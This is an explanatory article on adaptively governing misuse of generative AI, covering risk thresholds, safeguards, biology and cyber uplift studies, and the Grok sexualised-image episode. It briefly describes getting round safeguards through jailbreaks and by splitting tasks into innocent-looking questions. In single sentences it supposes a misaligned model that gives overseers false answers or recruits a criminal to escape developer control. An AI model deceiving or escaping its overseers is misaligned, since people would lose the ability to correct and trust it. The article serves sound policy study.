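# Adaptive Governance of Misuse Risks as Generative Models Grow More Capable

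## Misuse, model capability and the timing of rules

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, computer code and other material on request. The most capable ones are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and answer a question about chemistry. Criminals, hostile states and abusers can use these abilities too, and a more capable model can usually help them more. One way to deal with this is adaptive governance, in which governments or the companies that build the models write rules that tighten, loosen or otherwise change as evidence arrives about what the models can do and what harm people do with them.

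### Misuse and related terms

Misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes misuse from other kinds of damage largely by who has bad intent. A hacker who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure is misusing it. A model that knowingly, in a loose sense, gives its overseers a convincing but false answer is misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions. An AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line, unaware that the line needed maintenance, has made a mistake, because nobody intended harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions.

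The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Testing and ordinary safety engineering do much to prevent accidents, but misuse involves an adversary who looks for ways around them. The categories can still overlap. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it escape its developer's control. Shah and colleagues also count something as misuse only if the developer did not want it to happen. That condition suits a company's own safety plan better than a law, which must also cover careless and ill-meaning developers.

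Many of the abilities that worry governments are dual-use, meaning they can be used to protect or to harm. A locksmith's skill, for example, can let a family back into its home or let a burglar in. The most often discussed example in AI models is skill at finding software flaws. Defenders want to find zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed, in order to repair them, while attackers want to use them to break in. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins.

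Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than with the other tools available. By analogy, a beginner cook who already owns a good cookbook gains little from a recipe website but a lot from a chef on the telephone, who can hear what went wrong and suggest what to try next. A professional cook would gain little from either. Uplift therefore depends on the user's skill and existing tools as well as on the model.

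Marginal risk is the risk that a model or release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. For example, a new shop selling kitchen knives hardly changes the danger of a stabbing on a street that already has five such shops. Koessler and colleagues advise measuring the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also note that the choice of baseline is unsettled. It could be the world without AI, with today's models, or with the models that competitors are about to release. If every company picks the last of these, each can excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the recklessness it expects of the others. If the baseline rises with every release, a series of small increases in risk can also be accepted even though a single increase of the same total size would have been rejected.

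### The timing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. To avoid a technology's bad effects, society must know what those effects are and still be able to change the technology, but these two conditions rarely hold together. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say how to change it. Later the effects are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge wrote in a passage quoted in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time those problems were obvious, other technologies had developed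 around the car, and changing it meant changing them too.

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The argument for acting early is strongest where the harm would be very large, because it would be irresponsible to wait for it to happen before deciding what to do. Rules that apply before anyone has observed the harm they address are called pre-emptive regulation.

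In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, Parson argues that the dilemma is less disabling in practice than its starkest wording implies. Regulators have often coped well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways. A new factory may use a process that no inspector has seen before, but its chimney emits a known pollutant. Civil aviation and nuclear power were harder to understand in advance, but control made up for limited knowledge because these industries had a small number of competent operators, layers of redundant protection, and hardly any political opposition to strict safety rules.

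Parson finds the record worse where the danger depends on how people choose to use a versatile capability, and where one loose name covers many different technologies, as he says "artificial intelligence" does. Misuse of generative models fits both descriptions. Generative AI does share one helpful feature with aviation, because only a few companies train the most capable models and regulators can apply rules to them. That advantage weakens with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

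Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out such forecasts, but Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees and that even a rough forecast is enough to justify keeping some correctable options open.

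The objection is a good one and explains why testing is so prominent in AI governance. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, to inform decisions about safeguards or release. It can show that a harmful act has become feasible before anyone commits it, although it cannot show that anyone will. This is the sort of partial foresight that Croy had in mind.

### Rules that expect to change

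Policy scholars have several tools for deciding under this kind of uncertainty. A planned review obliges an agency to reopen a rule at a set time. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A conditional licence lets a product onto the market while its maker gathers the missing evidence. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, set a stricter standard for adaptation. The government must commit in advance to reconsider the rule from scratch and make a systematic effort to produce new evidence for doing so.

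They then examined 32 US federal initiatives to revise existing rules and found that only five met the standard. Six others were promises of reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any agency had carried them out. Some agencies changed rules without learning anything new. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the studies had led to an adjustment. The air quality programme was the best of the five. Congress ordered a scientific review of each standard every five years, and the Environmental Protection Agency often missed the deadline, sometimes acting only after a court order. Even so, the reviews shifted the soot rules from visible smoke to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5, as studies tied the smaller particles to disease.

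Medicines offer the clearest precedent for a conditional licence. In the exchange that Oye (2016) describes in *Lessons of the Past*, patients get a drug earlier, and in return regulators watch it more closely on the market and adjust the licence to what they see. The European Union has granted licences of this kind since 2006. Each lasts one year, can be renewed, and requires the company to carry out further studies. The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a report on the first ten years, counts 30 of them up to June 2016. Eleven had become ordinary licences, companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional. The authorities had not revoked or suspended any. The agency may have chosen well, and the 22 applications that failed in the same period suggest that it was selective. But regulators may also find it hard to take back a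 medicine once patients depend on it.

Blenrep, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, later tested this. It received conditional approval in August 2020 based on a mid-stage trial (Myeloma Patients Europe, 2023). The approval was subject to yearly reviews and depended on a second trial, which failed to confirm that the drug was effective. The cancer specialists consulted by the European Medicines Agency agreed that the trial had not confirmed this, but most thought the drug could still help some patients who had no other suitable treatment (European Medicines Agency, *EMA confirms recommendation for non-renewal of authorisation of multiple myeloma medicine Blenrep*). The agency advised against renewal, and the European Commission followed that advice on 23 February 2024 (European Medicines Agency, *Blenrep*). The Commission needed no new law because a conditional licence ends unless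 it is renewed.

### The parts of a trigger rule

The Blenrep decision contains the four parts that any adaptive rule needs. The trigger was a failure to confirm the drug's benefit, and the second trial provided evidence that the trigger had been met. The response, loss of the licence, was set from the start, and the Commission had the authority to decide.

AI companies have adopted the same structure in the form of if-then commitments, an idea Holden Karnofsky developed in a 2024 proposal. A company promises that if a model reaches a given capability, the company will either have specified safeguards in place or delay the work. Companies publish these promises in safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Governments can use the same format. In *Governing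 frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes that public bodies define triggers with automatic consequences, such as tighter access or suspension, and review the whole arrangement every three or six months. Nobody has yet tried this scheme.

A rule that lacks one of the four parts tends to fail in a recognisable way. Without a definite trigger, companies cannot tell whether the rule applies to them. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered models with "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious security risk. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that at least 180 publicly released models were large enough to qualify, and criticised the lack of a clear way for developers to tell which of these models performed well enough. Without evidence, whether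 a model meets the trigger is a matter of opinion. If nobody has decided on the response beforehand, the argument about what to do begins at a bad time, when the model is finished and has a launch date.

In all five of the American programmes that McCray and colleagues singled out, the people who assess the evidence work separately from the people who change the rule. In air safety, this separation dates from 1975, when Congress made accident investigators independent. Cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners in 1974, and critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had all resisted the investigators' recommendations. Under a typical AI safety framework, by contrast, the company chooses the trigger, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether to release the model.

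### Compute, capability or risk as the trigger

Rule-makers have three main quantities to choose from when they set a trigger, and Koessler and colleagues compare them in detail.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations, and the revoked US order used 10²⁶. A developer can forecast a model's training compute before training starts and measure it with little dispute. But training compute is a poor measure of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

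A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which new duties or safeguards apply. In the process Shah and colleagues describe, a developer works out how an attacker could cause severe harm, writes tasks that stand in for the abilities the attacker would need, and sets a score on those tasks as the threshold. Forecasting when a model will reach that score gives the developer time to prepare safeguards. Capability is a better indicator of risk than compute is, but the danger also depends on how many people want to do harm, how competent they are and how well society has prepared, and a test of the model measures none of these.

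A risk threshold is a stated level of expected harm judged too high to accept. Older industries use such thresholds. Under US aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A threshold for AI might limit how much a model may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

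Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled because they deal directly with what the public cares about. Risk thresholds put cyberattacks and biological weapons on a common scale, so that a company does not guard heavily against one and lightly against the other. They also let the company find the cheapest effective safeguard. Because the company commits to a limit before it knows its own result, it has less reason to argue that whatever it finds is acceptable.

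Such risks are hard to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator will accept a rise of at most one in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack, and that 50 groups seriously attempt one each year. To stay within that limit, the model could raise each group's chance of success by at most about one in 500,000 (0.0001 divided by 50). No experiment with a few hundred volunteers could detect so small a change. Intelligence services would have to supply the figure of 50, while the company knows what the model can do. There are few past incidents to learn from, and a company that wants to release its model has a strong incentive to produce a low estimate.

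Experience elsewhere also does not settle how much risk is tolerable. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, limits on the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds in sequence. A company or regulator first states the risk it will not accept. It then maps how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and day-to-day decisions rest mainly on it. Risk estimates are considered in those decisions but do not settle them, at least until the estimates improve. Mapping the paths to harm is easy to skip. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies mostly asked whether an ability could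 lead to disaster and neglected how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than the danger warrants. They add that regulators, rather than companies, are the legitimate body to decide how much risk the public should bear.

### Safeguards

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must usually add safeguards, measures that make misuse harder. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) groups current safeguards by where they act. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that experiments with such filtering are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. They can train the finished model to refuse harmful requests, which works until users find a jailbreak, a form of words that gets round the refusal. Once the model is in use, they can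 run classifiers, automatic filters that flag dangerous requests or answers, and suspend the accounts behind them. They can also limit access. Vetted access gives stronger or less restricted abilities only to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, and staged release opens a model in steps, each depending on what the developer learned from the last. All of these measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model, so protecting its weights, the trained parameters, from theft is a safeguard too. Shah and colleagues would also use AI to strengthen likely targets, for instance by patching vulnerable infrastructure quickly, so that an attacker who gets a dangerous ability has less to attack.

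## How more capable models change what misusers can do

Safety standards commonly define risk by the probability and severity of harm, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain. With misuse, somebody must first decide to attack and then manage to do it, so it helps to split the probability in two. For one kind of attacker over one year:

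Expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

"Expected" means the average over many such years, so rare disasters count even if most years have none. The total for several kinds of attacker is the sum of their figures.

### How capability moves each term

Some people who would like to do harm never try because they don't know how to start. A model that explains the first steps can lead some of them to try. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, describes an early classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots took less than an hour to suggest possible pandemic pathogens and ways to acquire them. Beginners lack this kind of information, although having it does not by itself give them the ability to act on it.

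Models help skilled people in different ways than they help beginners. Chan and colleagues expect experts to gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting in their own field, while experts in a neighbouring field can use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Either kind of help may raise the chance of success. A model can also increase the damage from each success if it lets a skilled group attempt something more ambitious. In one demonstration the review describes, researchers changed a generative drug-discovery model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within hours they had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Turning such a list into a weapon would still take much more work, but a chemist could do more with it than a beginner could.

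Automation also makes it easier to try many times. If a single try works 3% of the time, 50 independent tries give a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). This helps an attacker only if each failure wastes little time or money and goes unnoticed. That is often true of failed attempts to break into a computer, but a failed cell culture wastes days of work, and a failed purchase of a controlled material may bring the police.

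A model can reduce the human labour each attack needs. A gang that automates its routine work can go after more targets with the same staff, and a smaller gang has fewer members who might inform on it. As any given capability gets cheaper, this effect grows.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups, novices and experts, carry out extortion attacks on companies' computers. The novices are numerous, usually fail and do modest damage. The experts are few, succeed more often and pick valuable targets. A new model raises the novices' chance of success by a quarter of a percentage point and doubles the experts' chance. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

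| Attackers | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, before the model | 2,000 | 0.5% | $1 million | $10 million |
| Novices, with the model | 2,000 | 0.75% | $1 million | $15 million |
| Experts, before the model | 10 | 20% | $50 million | $100 million |
| Experts, with the model | 10 | 40% | $50 million | $200 million |

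The novices' gain adds five successful attacks a year and $5 million of expected harm. The experts' gain adds only two successful attacks but $100 million of expected harm. Ranking the two groups by number of attacks would therefore make the novices seem the greater concern, even though the experts' gain adds far more harm.

The novices' increase becomes the larger of the two if the model also draws in enough new attackers. With 20,000 attempts a year instead of 2,000, the novices' expected harm would reach $150 million, an increase of $140 million. The two increases are equal at about 14,700 attempts, roughly seven times the original number. Whether attempts would grow that much depends on how many people want to commit extortion and what they think would happen to them if they did.

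Novices and experts also call for different safeguards. Refusal training and automatic filters work tolerably well against novices, who know few ways around them. If these measures stopped nine in ten novices from getting the model's help, the added harm in the table would fall from $5 million to $500,000, and it would hardly matter that some got through. Experts can get around them by splitting a task into innocent-looking questions, or by using a stolen or downloaded model. If the filters stopped only half of the experts, $50 million of added harm would remain. Vetted access, protection of the model's weights and stronger defences at the most likely targets make more sense against experts, even though they do little about the many novices.

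Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish between types of misuser in biology. Lone actors gain information but still struggle with the physical work, while organised groups can pool skills and equipment to use that information. Insiders can get past the checks that stop outsiders. States may gain little relative to what they can already do, but a small improvement matters more in a well-equipped programme. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report uplift separately for each group, which few studies do.

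### Evidence from biology

By 2025 models were beating specialists on written tests. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that come up in the laboratory, while virologists answering questions within their own areas scored 22.1%. Such a score cannot establish whether the model would enable an untrained person to do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, the largest public one of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

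The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to a group that had the internet alone. Over eight weeks, both groups came to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Apart from safety training, they received no instruction in laboratory work, and they had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the researchers treated three as core: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to deliver genes.

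Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one. When the researchers later pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

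The AI group did better on some parts. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also broke the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group had completed the step. In terms of the formula, the models seem to have helped people start and get further, which could raise the number of serious attempts even if few succeed.

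Participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI access came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

One common explanation of the result is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another. Working for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task, which begins with a choice of fragments that anyone can make at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had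 ordered both right and wrong fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with the right fragments and method, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

So bad advice, which better models can fix, accounts for part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. They infer that a new trial could find more uplift. The 41% may overstate the novices' ability, though, since those who picked the right fragments were perhaps more careful anyway. Even with correct advice, novices would still have to complete the experiment.

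Their SecureBio colleagues go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026). They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques under supervision, or weeks alone, but years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They think the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the basic skills. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the people without AI learned to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth, a task the researchers had expected to be harder. But only five of those 76 people finished the core sequence, even with a stocked laboratory, wages and no need to hide their work.

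*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems done entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, they also outperformed experts who had only the internet. Earlier studies found much smaller effects. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans made with and without a model.

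A fourfold increase in accuracy can still leave most answers wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on Zhang's study, puts novices' accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. These figures are best treated as approximate, since their ratio is closer to 3.4 than to 4.16, but accuracy is clearly low even with models. Such a gain matters most to people who can check the answers, which novices usually can't do.

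AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a series of steps, may narrow the gap between computer work and laboratory work. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on specialist biology software that normally takes training to use. Many scored at or near 80% when asked which program performs a given function, but every model did worse when it had to apply that knowledge to a realistic design scenario. Agents could run the two programs the researchers chose, but most did so inconsistently. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user would struggle to predict what a particular agent needs. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote scripts that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. Where such a robot is available,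 a lack of hands-on laboratory skill matters less.

Almost all of this evidence concerns novices, although experts contributed most of the harm in the worked example. A trial with experts is much harder to run. In a post by one of the people who ran the Boston trial, the research non-profit METR (2026) points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Researchers would also have to be more careful about what such a study might teach its participants.

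### Evidence from cyber security

Comparable measurements cover a longer period for cyber attacks and come mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models from several developers since November 2023. Models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks at the start of 2024. The average was 50% by the time AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025.

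The institute also measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a hacking task can be before the model's success rate drops below 80%. Task length is the time human experts take, either measured or estimated by experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* records that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months. The revision raises the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. METR's separate measurements of software engineering imply a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months.

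Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well past the trend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two later OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into a better-protected test network in every completed run. By then the time horizon had become hard to measure, because the test suite contains only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models now solve nearly all of them. The institute cannot tell whether the newest models mark a faster trend or a single jump, and it does not offer its curve as a prediction.

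Counts of software flaws could provide a rough check on what happens outside the laboratory, but they are easy to misread. Suppose the number of newly recorded flaws doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 in a year, while the share that attackers exploit stays at 1%. The number of exploited flaws then also doubles, from 500 to 1,000. Even that number doesn't measure how many people are harmed. One flaw in a widely used product can do more damage than hundreds in obscure ones, and a flaw that defenders find and repair early may never hurt anyone. More recorded flaws can also be a sign of better defence, because a flaw often enters the records when somebody reports it so that it can be fixed.

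### Influence operations

An influence operation is a covert attempt to shape opinion, usually by a state using false identities. A model can produce articles, comments and forged documents quickly and cheaply, so operators can attempt more of these operations, but they still have to find an audience by other means.

A newspaper article reaches readers only if an editor accepts it, and a comment from an unknown account may go unnoticed however well written. A more fluent model would not obviously remove these obstacles, but a more capable agent might do some of the work of pitching to editors and keeping false biographies consistent.

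The damage is hard to measure. Investigators can count the articles a campaign placed, but they can't tell from the count whether readers believed or acted on them. An AI company can report only the operations it catches on its own service, so its figures would leave out operators who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

### Why a test score is not a forecast of harm

A capability evaluation mostly measures one part of the formula, the chance of success, and usually for only some of the steps an attack requires. Even that estimate can be too high or too low.

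Testers score a model too low when they fail to draw out what it can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task in its time-horizon tests to keep results comparable over the years, and acknowledges that this understates what recent models can achieve. In Zhang's study, the models working alone often did better than the novices they were meant to help. METR adds that users need time to learn a new model's strengths, and that other companies may take months to build tools that make it more useful. An attacker could wait for those tools, but testers usually can't because they have a launch date to meet.

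Test scores overstate the risk of harm when the test leaves out difficult steps. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and did not make them obtain materials or set up equipment. In AISI's earlier simulated attacks, the model started inside a small network that nobody was defending. The overstatement can be large. If an attack has five stages and an attacker has a 50% chance of passing each, the chance of completing the attack is about 3%. A model that makes success at one stage certain raises that chance to only about 6%, but it would get a perfect score on a test of that stage alone.

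No test of the model measures attackers' motives, either. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* is one attempt to link a test result to an outcome. Its forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the Boston trial found a fivefold uplift. That doubling could occur if novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk and became five times as dangerous while everyone else stayed the same, because the total would go from 1 to 0.75 + 1.25, which is 2. The forecasters may have reasoned differently, but any such estimate needs a figure for the novices' share of the risk, and the trial doesn't supply one.

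Defences also change, sometimes because of the same models. Security teams told AISI that recent models had brought significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. Attackers still have an advantage, because defenders have to protect every machine and an attacker needs only one that is unpatched. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations of every kind that the progress of AI had changed their risks.

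Better trials would narrow some of these gaps, but they are slow. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it ran. METR therefore proposes laboratory trials about twice a year to show how far the quick tests in between can be trusted. This works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, so it does not suit open-weight models. The safeguards must also already exist when a trial gives a bad result, and the recent filters for chemical and biological requests probably took months to build.

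### Does misuse lag behind capability?

Models can now do much that would be useful to terrorists, but no AI-enabled mass attack has followed. One explanation is that criminals and armed groups take time to notice a new tool, learn it and reorganise around it, and that safeguards restrict access to the strongest abilities for a while before they spread. On this view, a year without an attack is weak evidence that the next year will be safe. The other explanation is that capability was never the main constraint. Would-be attackers lacked the motive, materials, discipline or nerve, and those who had all four could carry out an attack without AI.

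The evidence above gives some support to each side. In the Boston trial, about as many people finished the core tasks without a model as with one, which fits the idea that something other than access to AI held them back. But the participants' notebooks suggest that bad advice caused some of the failures, and better models give better advice. For cyber attacks, records of exploited flaws could help settle the question. If attackers already have all the flaws they can use, doubling the supply should leave the number they exploit roughly unchanged, so the exploited share should fall by about half. If a shortage of flaws was holding them back, the share should fall less or stay level. Even a level share would suggest a shortage but not prove it, since there may be more attackers for other reasons, or investigators may have become better at spotting exploitation.

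How soon a new capability leads to harm depends largely on how many steps remain after the model produces its output. A person who wants to humiliate someone with a sexualised image needs little more than the image, so harm can follow almost at once. A fraudster still has to find a victim and collect the money, and a would-be bioterrorist still has months of physical work to do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led international body, describes a similar pattern. It treats crime, damage to public information and disruption of critical systems as areas where considerable harm has already occurred, and finds that the conditions for catastrophe remain poorly understood.

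The record of misuse is hard to interpret because safeguards affect it. If few people misuse a well-guarded model, the safeguards may be working, or there may have been little misuse to prevent. Companies' reports help a little. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which people used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research. The users were scientists, the group on which the public trials provide the least evidence. Five disclosed cases cannot establish how common such use is, and an alarming question from a scientist may have an innocent purpose.

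A clearer answer would need predictions that can be checked later. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) makes nine predictions about how such an attack may happen, and looks for its likely causes in mistakes by developers, distributors and governments. The delay theory implies that misuse should rise some months after a capability becomes widely available, particularly among people who previously lacked the skill. If capability is not the constraint, most people caught misusing models should be those who could already do the work, and their number should change little when a stronger model appears. To test which explanation is right, investigators would have to record what offenders could do before using a model, as well as that they used one.

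## Grok's image editing and rules made after the harm

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make millions of sexualised pictures, many from photographs of real women and some from photographs of children. Elon Musk's AI company xAI develops Grok and owned X at the time. xAI and governments mostly acted after the pictures had spread, so this is a case of reactive governance.

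### What changed technically

Grok handles images as well as text. Hobbyists had been using machine learning to make sexual fakes of real people since the late 2010s, and by 2023 phone apps let users with no technical skill "nudify" a photograph. But those users still had to find an app, upload the photograph and find somewhere to share the result.

PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) dates the launch of Grok's image-editing feature to 29 December 2025. The feature let anyone on X alter a stranger's photograph for free by replying to it with a one-line instruction such as "put her in a bikini". Grok posted the altered picture in the same public conversation, where the woman and her followers could see it at once.

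The added risk from Grok's image editing came from putting it inside a large social network. Other tools could already do the same thing, so an assessment of the model's capabilities alone would have found little marginal risk. As an indication of the earlier scale, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

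### How many images

Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. These totals come from an analytics company that collects posts on X, and they include harmless images.

Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one that identified women and one that judged whether the picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them were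 sexualised, which implies about 3 million in all. The centre's total is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. A third analysis, of a single day in early January, found 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 a day, which is reasonably close to the 200,000 or so a day in Conger and colleagues' estimate.

The centre found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any mistakes in judging age. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that users made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This claim is too strong, because the true number could be lower and the centre's definition of "sexualised" included ordinary swimwear, which may not meet the legal definition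 of abuse material.

These figures exclude Grok's separate website and app, where the pictures could be much more explicit. The non-profit AI Forensics recovered about 800 pieces of content from them and judged that almost 10% showed very young-looking, photorealistic people in sexual acts. X was also slow to remove images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

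### The responses in order

Reports that Grok would put women in bikinis or lingerie on request first appeared in May 2025, but they led to no effective restriction. On 8 January 2026, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, it said the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still put people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

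Indonesia blocked Grok outright on 10 January, followed by Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. The blocks lasted from five days to about three weeks. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs after the company added safeguards or promised to.

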